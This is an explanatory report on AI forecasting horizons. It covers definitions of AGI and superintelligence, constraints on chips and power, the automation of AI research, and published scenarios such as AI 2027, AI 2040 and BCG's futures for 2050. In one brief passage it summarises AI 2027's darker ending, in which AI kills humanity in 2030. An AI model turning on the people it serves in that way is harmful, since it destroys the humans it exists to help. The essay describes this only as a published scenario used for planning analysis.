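# Why AI forecasts thin out after about 2030, and how to plan for a transition with no known endpoint

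## What is the difference between a forecast, a scenario and a backcast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict when AI systems will reach particular abilities and what will follow. Forecasters use surveys of researchers, prediction markets, trends in computing power and written stories of the future. Governments, companies and research institutes use the results to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Most of the detail in this literature covers the years up to about 2030. Few descriptions cover the world after AI has far surpassed human ability, though that period worries many planners most.

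A forecast answers the question "what will happen?" and carries a date or a probability. A scenario answers "what could happen?" with a coherent account of one way events could go, which planners use to test their plans. A backcast answers "how could we get there?" by starting from a future that someone wants and working backward to the steps that could lead to it. This division comes from futures studies, where *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorted the field's methods by what their users need to know. Everyday usage is looser, and the paper itself applies "scenario" to all three because many practitioners do, though it acknowledges that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have rejected using the word for predictions.

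### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people, or than large organisations, in nearly every domain. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, whether that takes months or decades.

Each of these definitions leaves room for argument, and AGI leaves the most. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe eight definitions in circulation. Three of the bars that forecasters use most are:

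- AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues adopt roughly this one, which resembles the wording of OpenAI's charter.
- AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, use this one.
- AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which some forecasters call "top-expert-dominating AI".

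These are a long way apart. An AI that argues a legal case as well as the median adult is a poor lawyer.

Public statements in autumn 2026 disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In October, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put AGI at 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago under some older definitions, while under others current systems still lack essential faculties.

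Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two phrases sound close to equivalent. Both dates look late compared with current forecasts, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any AGI date given without a definition.

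Superintelligence has the same problem. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, produced with the AI model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts. Genewein and colleagues offer a more demanding and more concrete standard, and one proof does not settle whether a system meets it. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, would need perhaps a tenth of the time, and would do this across virtually all domains.

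Sarma and colleagues contrast two measures of AI takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which would still be far faster than any growth on record. The two measures can give different results. If the gains accumulate inside laboratories before companies sell anything, superintelligence could arrive while economic statistics look ordinary.

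### What a date can refer to

Even people who share a definition may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability:** an AI system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people use that ability in widespread products or ways of working.
- **Transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

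Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, in which case past delays would be a poor guide.

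The first two stages lie closest together in AI research, because the company that builds the system is also its first customer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that developers can put an improved system to work on its successor almost at once. It cites Anthropic's figures that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. Much of this can happen out of public view, so someone who waits for transformation to appear in the labour statistics would learn of it late.

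### One example, three questions

The automation of AI research also shows how the three kinds of statement differ.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, and it needs an event, a date, a rough probability and a condition. For example, in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human team with no AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, but this is a less complete statement because *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports it without a probability.

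Of the three, only a forecast can turn out wrong simply because events went another way, so the evidence behind it matters a great deal. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given the same milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The main cause of the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. The 2027 date depends heavily on this estimate, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that the tasks AI can handle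 in real work are much shorter than influential forecasts projected, and that at OpenAI they have lengthened much more slowly. Naam has little data from Anthropic and METR's estimate concerns only Anthropic, so the two findings could both be true.

Forecasters can also leave the period loose and give a precise probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on other questions.

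**What could happen?** Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the loop speeds up only if the automated workforce grows quickly enough to make up for that, and otherwise it fades. On central estimates from past data, the workforce would grow quickly enough. If those estimates kept holding after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

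The same paper also gives grounds for a much slower scenario. Developers test new ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments need ever more computing power as the leading models grow, a chip shortage could prevent software improvements alone from setting off an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. A planner can use both scenarios without deciding which is likelier. For example, suppose a government proposes to review every major new model for ninety days before release. That may be workable in the slow scenario, but in the fast one the developer's internal systems would advance during the review by more than two years' worth of progress at today's pace.

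The think tank CFG intended *The future of AI* for this use. It offers policymakers five futures, from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. A scenario can give precise dates without being a forecast. AI 2027, a detailed story published in 2025, shows AGI arriving earlier than its authors' median estimate. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, say it depicts roughly their mode, the single most likely course.

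**How could we get there?** A backcast starts from a goal and works backward to the steps needed to reach it. Suppose the goal is that when AI does most AI research, people outside the companies can still see what is happening and slow it down. To slow it down, a government needs legal and technical means that it has prepared beforehand, since events would move too fast for ordinary lawmaking. To know when to use them, it needs agreed measures of how much research AI is doing and how fast AI is improving. To have those measures, it must first get companies to report them in a standard form, which a legislature could require now. Chan and colleagues recommend all of these steps, though they do not present them as a backcast. A backcast does not predict that any government will take these steps.

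AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is also goal-led, though it takes the form of a story. It describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's members expect very rapid progress unless someone intervenes, so 2040 is not their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

### Structural breaks and deep uncertainty

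Two further ideas explain why all three tools get harder to use as they reach further ahead.

A structural break is a change in the relationships that produced past data, so that a model fitted to those data no longer holds. For example, a household might predict its winter electricity bill from the last five winters. An unusually cold January will raise the bill, but the old rule that colder weather means somewhat more electricity use still holds. If the household then replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump, electricity heats the whole house. The old bills are then of very little use for predicting the next one, and they contained no sign that the change was coming.

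Extrapolating a trend assumes that no such change is coming. Sarma and colleagues say that extrapolating AI trends cannot predict either a breakthrough or a plateau. Automated AI research is an obvious candidate for such a change. Past data come from a time when people did the research and their numbers grew slowly. If AI systems do the research, their makers can enlarge the workforce by running more copies.

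Deep uncertainty means that the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how things work, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each outcome would be. A die roll is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone accepts the odds. By contrast, three siblings deciding whether their frail father should keep living alone may disagree about what is causing his falls, how likely he is to fall again, and whether his independence is worth the danger. More information would help with the first two disagreements but might not help with the third.

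Sarma and colleagues find that AI experts with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. Averaging their answers would hide the reasons they disagree. The RAND team therefore advises planners to ask how to prepare for a range of futures, and to use forecasts to structure that range.

### Transitions with and without a known endpoint

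Some large changes have an endpoint that people can describe in advance. When a country moves from coal to clean power, the goal is a grid that supplies the electricity people need without carbon emissions from its power stations. People may disagree about many things, including nuclear power, cost and speed, but they could agree on a test for whether the country had reached the goal. They can also measure how far it still has to go, and the country could maintain the result once it got there. Engineers can sketch the finished grid, count the lines and storage it requires, and work back to the permits that someone must sign this year.

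A move to superintelligence has no such sketch. Superintelligence is a region on a scale of ability, and systems can go on improving after they enter it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a better picture than the usual one of a single step from the world before AGI to the world after it. They ask where human society will "end up" but do not answer. The scale does have a known end, a theoretical "universal AI" that performs best on average across all tasks a computer could in principle pose. People could only approximate such a machine, and its definition doesn't specify who would control it, how people would live alongside it, or whether any arrangement between them would last.

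There may still be a stable final state. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually levels off. They also allow that AGI could prove to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. But even if growth does level off, a planner can conclude only that change will slow at some point, not what society will be like then or whether anyone would want to live in it.

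This gap affects backcasts the most, because a backcast has to start from the end state. A forecast can still date a milestone, and a scenario can follow events for as long as its author has something definite to say. In AI 2040, superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would. A plan can aim for that delay, but a later arrival date doesn't describe the world that follows.

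## How far ahead do published AI forecasts reach, and what do they leave out?

Official work on the future of AI mostly stops at 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five futures to test their plans against. The office wrote its first set in 2023 and kept the same end date when it revised them in June 2026, so the scenarios now look about four years ahead instead of seven. In the fastest, "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, which is close to the threshold of superintelligence. The scenario does not cover what happens after that.

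Three of these forecasts extend to 2030: the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, which extends current trends in investment, computing power and test scores. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook for decision-makers, covers only the next 36 months, to 2029.

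Some publications extend past 2030, including the AI Futures Project's two stories, AI 2027 and AI 2040, and *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) by the writer L Rudolf L. The consulting firm BCG describes four versions of 2050. A large survey of AI researchers and an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute give dates and probabilities for later decades. The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues discusses superintelligence without tying it to a year, as does Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill.

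Nobody appears to have published a systematic review that sorts AI scenarios by how far ahead they reach. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers much of the same literature but sorts it by method. The twelve publications below are a sample chosen to include long-range work, so they probably make such work look more common than it is.

| Publication | Date | Last year described | Does it describe life after superintelligence? |
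|---|---|---|---|
| L Rudolf L, *A History of the Future* | February 2025 | 2040, then an undated ending | Partly, and vaguely after 2040 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 2035 | Yes, briefly |
| Epoch AI | September 2025 | 2030 | No |
| Survey of AI researchers | October 2025 | 2116, as a median date | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | From November 2025 | 2040 | No |
| Forethought | January 2026 | None | Lists good conditions, not a society |
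| OECD | February 2026 | 2030 | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | 2030 | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | None | Describes abilities, not a society |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030 | No |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | 2040, then an epilogue | Yes, in the epilogue and a supplement |
| BCG | Undated | 2050 | No |

### Dates are easier to find than descriptions

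Some published forecasts look past 2030. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports median estimates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. Another example is the scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*.

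The survey's dates are sensitive to when and how the questions are asked. Grace and colleagues had asked similar questions a year earlier, in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The direction of the change is informative because other methods show it too, but the dates themselves are too unstable to be a good basis for a plan.

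More importantly, the forecast that machines may do every job by 2116 leaves out how people will get an income by then and who will own the machines. The survey did ask researchers to rate the long-run effects on humanity from extremely good to extremely bad. Their ratings indicate how worried they are, but not what kind of society they expect, because many incompatible societies could be "extremely good".

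The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the same limitation. It repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and others, and some of the questions are about 2040. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by then as electricity or the car. That forecast is compatible with very different political outcomes, since Sweden and North Korea both have electricity.

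Interest in 2040 also predates the current wave of scenarios. In *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) reported that some experts expected people to have to reinvent or replace major institutions. Descriptions of the replacements are much rarer.

### A long horizon can leave superintelligence out

The scenarios in the sample that look furthest ahead are BCG's four futures for 2050, and the AI in them is fairly modest. BCG built them from 100 "megatrends", more than a century of historical data and dozens of expert interviews. In "AI Abundance", labour productivity in rich countries grows by 5.7 percent a year, compared with 2 percent today. Average working time falls from 2,100 hours a year to 1,600, but most people still have jobs. In "Digital Darwinism", corporations dominate, people spend most of their time in virtual reality with AI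 companions, and the richest 1 percent hold nearly half the world's wealth. World output grows by 4 percent a year in that scenario. Of the other two, one centres on rival military and economic blocs and the other on climate cooperation.

These would be large changes by historical standards. Productivity growth of 5.7 percent a year would quadruple output per hour over 25 years. In AI 2040, though, the economy doubles about once a year when growth peaks, and so quadruples in two years. AI 2040 presents this as the cautious path.

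BCG accepts that AI and robotics could produce a world "almost beyond imagination" but judges this unlikely within 25 years, and argues that leaders should focus on probable futures. It keeps even its more dramatic numbers near historical precedent. For example, governments in its "Battling Blocs" scenario spend 7 percent on defence, which BCG compares with a Cold War peak of 6.2 percent.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND give nearly the opposite advice. They want governments to prepare for AI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. Those planners prepare because the consequences would be so serious, without first agreeing that a war is likely. Sarma and colleagues also warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that seem probable.

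BCG excludes superintelligence from its scenario planning for 2050, so the results can't show what life after superintelligence would be like. That choice is reasonable for a company deciding where to build a factory, since the company can do little about a world in which machines build factories without human help. It is much less reasonable for a government, which would still have citizens to protect in that world.

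### Three stories that go further

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow events month by month through 2027 and then year by year to 2030, but warn that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. In the darker of the story's two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030, and one paragraph covers the next five years. By 2035, there are rings of satellites around the sun, and laboratories and datacentres across the Earth.

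The hopeful ending stops around 2030, with a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. Poverty has ended and rockets are leaving for the rest of the solar system. Until then, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI. The writers think the committee could plausibly give up its power or use it to end democracy, and they leave open which it would do, though this is probably the most important political question in the story.

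L Rudolf L's history describes ordinary life in far more detail. In it, office workers in rich countries spend a few hours a day approving decisions made by AI by the early 2030s. Mass firings are surprisingly rare, because they provoke public anger and sometimes remove someone who turns out to be essential. But companies stop hiring, so young people suffer most, and poorer countries lose the call-centre work and other services they used to export.

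Then robots arrive in large numbers. A 2033 American law lets people borrow to buy robots and obtain a licence to rent out their services locally. A man in Prescott, Arizona, can own ten plumbing robots, do almost no work himself, and count as a small businessman rather than a welfare recipient. In the European Union, nearly everyone lives on state payments distributed through a patronage network too complicated for unaided humans to understand. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. After an internal struggle, the Chinese Communist Party commits to maintaining a population of at least a billion Han Chinese, with a guaranteed standard of living.

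Much of this may be wrong, but it is specific enough for a reader to argue with in a way that a median date is not. For instance, the licences in the story mostly enrich whoever has the best local connections, and a reader can ask whether they would do that or spread income instead.

The detail in Rudolf's story depends on the assumption that, around 2030, AI systems are incomprehensibly better than people at mathematics and programming but only about as good as people at long tasks where success is hard to measure. Humans therefore still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments. Some readers objected that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously just when it ought to speed up. Rudolf replied that progress does not slow down, but that AI research still needs expensive experiments, and that people barely notice further gains because a shortage of intelligence no longer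 holds back the rest of the economy. If the objectors are right, the story can describe the 2030s only because it makes superintelligence much weaker than it would be.

By 2040 in Rudolf's scenario, robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, roughly 500 for every person alive, up from about one billion five years earlier. Manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, and a growing share of it serves AI activity that no human follows. People still own the assets on paper. The institutions described in earlier chapters gradually drop out of the story at about the point where people stop making decisions. Rudolf says little about the longer-term future beyond the general principle that whatever spreads fastest will shape what happens.

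AI 2040 avoids some of this difficulty by postponing superintelligence. Most of its detail concerns a world where AI surpasses top human experts but governments have stopped it from going much further. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give the main figures in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap its growth. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a "citizens' dividend". Kokotajlo is much less definite about social change, and predicts mainly that new political factions and ideologies would replace today's.

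The main story of Plan A ends when superintelligence arrives in 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what follows. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains that the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. So at least part of the apparent gap in forecasts comes from writers deciding what a respectable document can include.

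The epilogue does take a specific position on property. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a response by a reader who would be grateful for the future that AI 2040 depicts, objects that people's wealth before AGI would become permanent ownership of resources in space, leaving a permanent underclass, though one that was rich by 2026 standards. Objections like this are possible only because the epilogue is concrete, but its writers don't seem firmly committed to the details. One member of the AI Futures Project told readers that people should in practice mostly hand such questions to AI by that stage, and that the team had wanted to sketch what an answer might look like.

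### Has almost no one offered a positive vision?

In January 2026 MacAskill wrote in *Viatopia* that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence". The AI 2027 team had similarly complained in 2025 that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Both were introducing their own work, meant to help fill the gap, which is a reason to check the claim against other people's work.

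Two well-known books describe possible long-term futures, but neither explains in detail how a good society after superintelligence would govern itself. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers at length what could give life meaning once technology has solved humanity's practical problems, but it mostly assumes that the politics went well. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives a detailed account of the institutions, wages and cities of an economy run by copies of scanned human brains, but Hanson offers it as a prediction rather than a goal.

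AI 2040, which appeared six months after MacAskill's essay, is a better counterexample. It is hopeful, it describes laws and incomes, and its epilogue continues past the arrival of superintelligence. Others have started to build on it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes an idea from AI 2040's space supplement and considers how anyone could enforce agreements between distant settlements, including a case where a trading partner has kept its side of a bargain for two million years.

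MacAskill's statement was therefore too strong when applied to all serious thought on the subject. It was close to right in January 2026 about societies described in enough detail for a reader to judge them, and it needs only a small correction now. MacAskill's own proposal does not describe such a society either, since it concerns an intermediate state from which people could work out where to go next.

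### How large is the gap?

Four of the twelve publications in the sample stop at 2030, and two give no dates. Of the six that reach further, the survey and the panel give only numbers, and BCG leaves out superintelligence. The other three are stories, two of them from one small organisation. AI 2040 has six authors. Axios' *First look* (2026) names two of them, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on AI 2027. Most of the available detail therefore depends on a few people's assumptions, and if those are wrong, there are few other descriptions to use.

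The three stories cover the economy best. They include growth rates, numbers of robots and, in AI 2040, people's incomes. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the citizens' dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices. The stories are much weaker on who holds power. In AI 2040, which gives the most definite answer, AI systems that people have come to trust receive the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, while elected and party leaders continue to run everyday policy. It is less clear how long that division would last once the same systems became superintelligent.

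Many detailed accounts cover the years to 2030, a few stories cover the 2030s, and a small literature discusses who might own galaxies in the far future. Almost nothing covers the decades in between, which most people alive today could expect to see. BCG's is the only publication in the sample that describes 2050, when a child born in 2026 will turn 24.

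## Why does the detail run out around 2030?

The detail runs out partly because AI companies have improved their models by using more chips, electricity and money every year, and forecasters can extend those trends for only a few years before they reach limits. Many forecasters also expect AI to take over AI research around 2030, and find it hard to describe what follows. They may also stop there because they like round numbers and get little credit for claims that nobody can check for decades. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about how far ahead forecasts made in 2029 will reach.

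### Chips, electricity and money

According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a company could probably train a model by 2030 with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large. Epoch AI looked at four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays caused by huge numbers of chips waiting for one another. It expected electricity to run short first and chip production second. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimates of the available power as 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run at one site and 2 to 45 gigawatts for a run spread across several regions.

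Later estimates of demand are mostly above the single-site range. *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (PYMNTS, April 2025) reported Epoch AI's projection that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. If these estimates are right, companies will have to spread their largest runs over several sites, or find more power for one site than Epoch AI first thought likely.

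The 2026 figures show fast growth and only a slight slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports OpenAI's internal forecast that its capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5 times a year, down from three times a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI also expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

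Chips look like the tighter constraint. Benjamin Todd explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because AI has taken a rising share of the most advanced factories. That share is already around half, so it can double only once more. After that, supply depends on how quickly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can build factories, which depends in turn on how quickly the Dutch company ASML can build the machines that print the chips. Todd thinks that even with ASML working at full capacity, chip production might grow only about 20 percent a year from 2029. There are already signs of a shortage. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin noted in July 2026 that the rent for a chip released in 2022 had risen by half since December, although old chips normally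 get cheaper.

Enough money might loosen these limits. Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026, while Todd notes that TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years. If a lack of factories kept AI companies from earning trillions of dollars in revenue, somebody would probably pay for more. But construction takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data centre, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion site, due in late 2029 or 2030. Forecasters can therefore count announced projects due by about 2030, but very few due later.

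Steady progress also requires an ever larger research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and it can't repeat that tenfold growth many more times. Todd concludes that AI will reach a "moment of truth" around 2028–2032. By then, either AI systems earn enough money and do enough research to sustain their own progress, or progress slows. Todd very roughly gives a 40 percent chance to transformative AI within a few years, 30 percent to a medium path that reaches it before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, and says these estimates can shift by 25 points from day to day.

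### What ten years of growth would add up to

Genewein and colleagues combine these inputs into a single quantity, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms by 3 times. The three multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

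Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10, which gives a ten-billionfold increase over ten years. If spending stops growing and the other two trends continue, the product is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. They round that down to 4, which gives about a millionfold over ten years. (Without the rounding, the two results are 32 billion and 3.4 million.)

They apply the lower figure to the cost of running a fixed task. An AI job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So a great deal could still change even if spending stayed flat. If effective compute grew 4.5 times a year, it would take a little over fifteen years to grow ten-billionfold, instead of ten.

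The flat-spending case is close to what Todd thinks could happen after 2029. If the number of chips grows 20 percent a year and each year's chips are 30 percent better, computing power grows about 1.56 times a year. The figure for algorithms is less certain because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and slower growth in computing power would probably slow that work too. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, or about 59,000-fold in a decade.

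The gap between that slow case and the full trend is about 200-fold after four years and more than 500,000-fold after ten. Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not settle what AI could do with it, since Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow in a straight line, exponentially or anywhere in between. A writer can cover a 200-fold gap with a fast story and a slow one, but a single detailed account of 2036 seems unlikely to represent the much wider range of possibilities by then.

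Limits on inputs still can't fully explain why the detail runs out, because 2035 should look more like 2030, and be easier to describe, if progress slows after 2030. In Todd's slowest scenario, AI automates a lot of work but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. A forecaster who expected that could write about 2040 in some detail, much as BCG did for 2050. The limits create two possible paths, only one of which leads to a familiar world.

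### The point where AI takes over the research

In a note within AI 2027, the AI Futures Project explained why its forecast becomes less certain after 2026. The forecast through 2026 relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI in the story greatly speeds up AI research, so the team had to adjust those trends upwards and guess by how much. It thought events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than described.

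If this is why detail runs out, the horizon depends on when forecasters expect AI to take over research, and they keep changing their minds. Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. The group moved its dates later during 2025. By about the end of that year, it was forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

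Three months later, the dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave new medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Much of the change came from METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every 4. Impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks an automated coder would need to manage, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. This second revision is a judgement about how capable an automated coder must be, which METR's data can't settle.

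Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a method simple enough to do by hand. It starts from how much faster programmers work when they use AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates are:

- AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed.
- This gain doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19.

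Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone around the middle of 2028. The result doesn't depend much on the starting number. If AI makes programmers only 4 percent faster today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable figure, the same calculation gives about 44 months and a date in 2030.

The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is weaker. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median from people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is an average from a later survey, so they aren't directly comparable. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's five-month figure partly allows for these problems.

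By November 2026, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These later forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

Other forecasters give later dates, though many are still close to 2030. During 2026, Wiblin moved his expectations about a year earlier, and he now finds fully automated AI research in 2028 plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away and argues for spreading expectations over a wide range of dates.

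These dates partly depend on the limits described above. Forecasters think a breakthrough is most likely while computing power and the research workforce are growing fastest, which is now. If it hasn't come by the early 2030s, Todd expects the chance of it in any given year to fall substantially. A respondent on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly argued that computing and labour grow more slowly the further out one projects, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. The probability is therefore concentrated before about 2032 and spread thinly over many years after that. A writer can set a scenario in the earlier period and call it the most likely course, but no later year stands out in the same way.

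### Calendars, markets and reputations

None of this explains why so many organisations pick exactly 2030. The Government Office for Science kept that date when it revised its scenarios in 2026, although AI timelines and construction plans had both changed a great deal since 2023. If the office had based the date on either, it would probably have moved it. It more likely chose 2030 because ministers already use that round number for other targets, though it may also have wanted to keep the two sets of scenarios comparable.

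Fear of looking foolish is harder to observe, but one well-known forecaster has admitted to something like it. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo planned to continue it "all the way to AGI and beyond" but "chickened out" and published only the part up to 2026, as Kokotajlo explained when introducing AI 2027 for the AI Futures Project. Neither AGI nor a shortage of chips made the story stop there. The remark is a little ambiguous, since people lose their nerve more easily when a task is hard, so the difficulty of forecasting may have contributed too.

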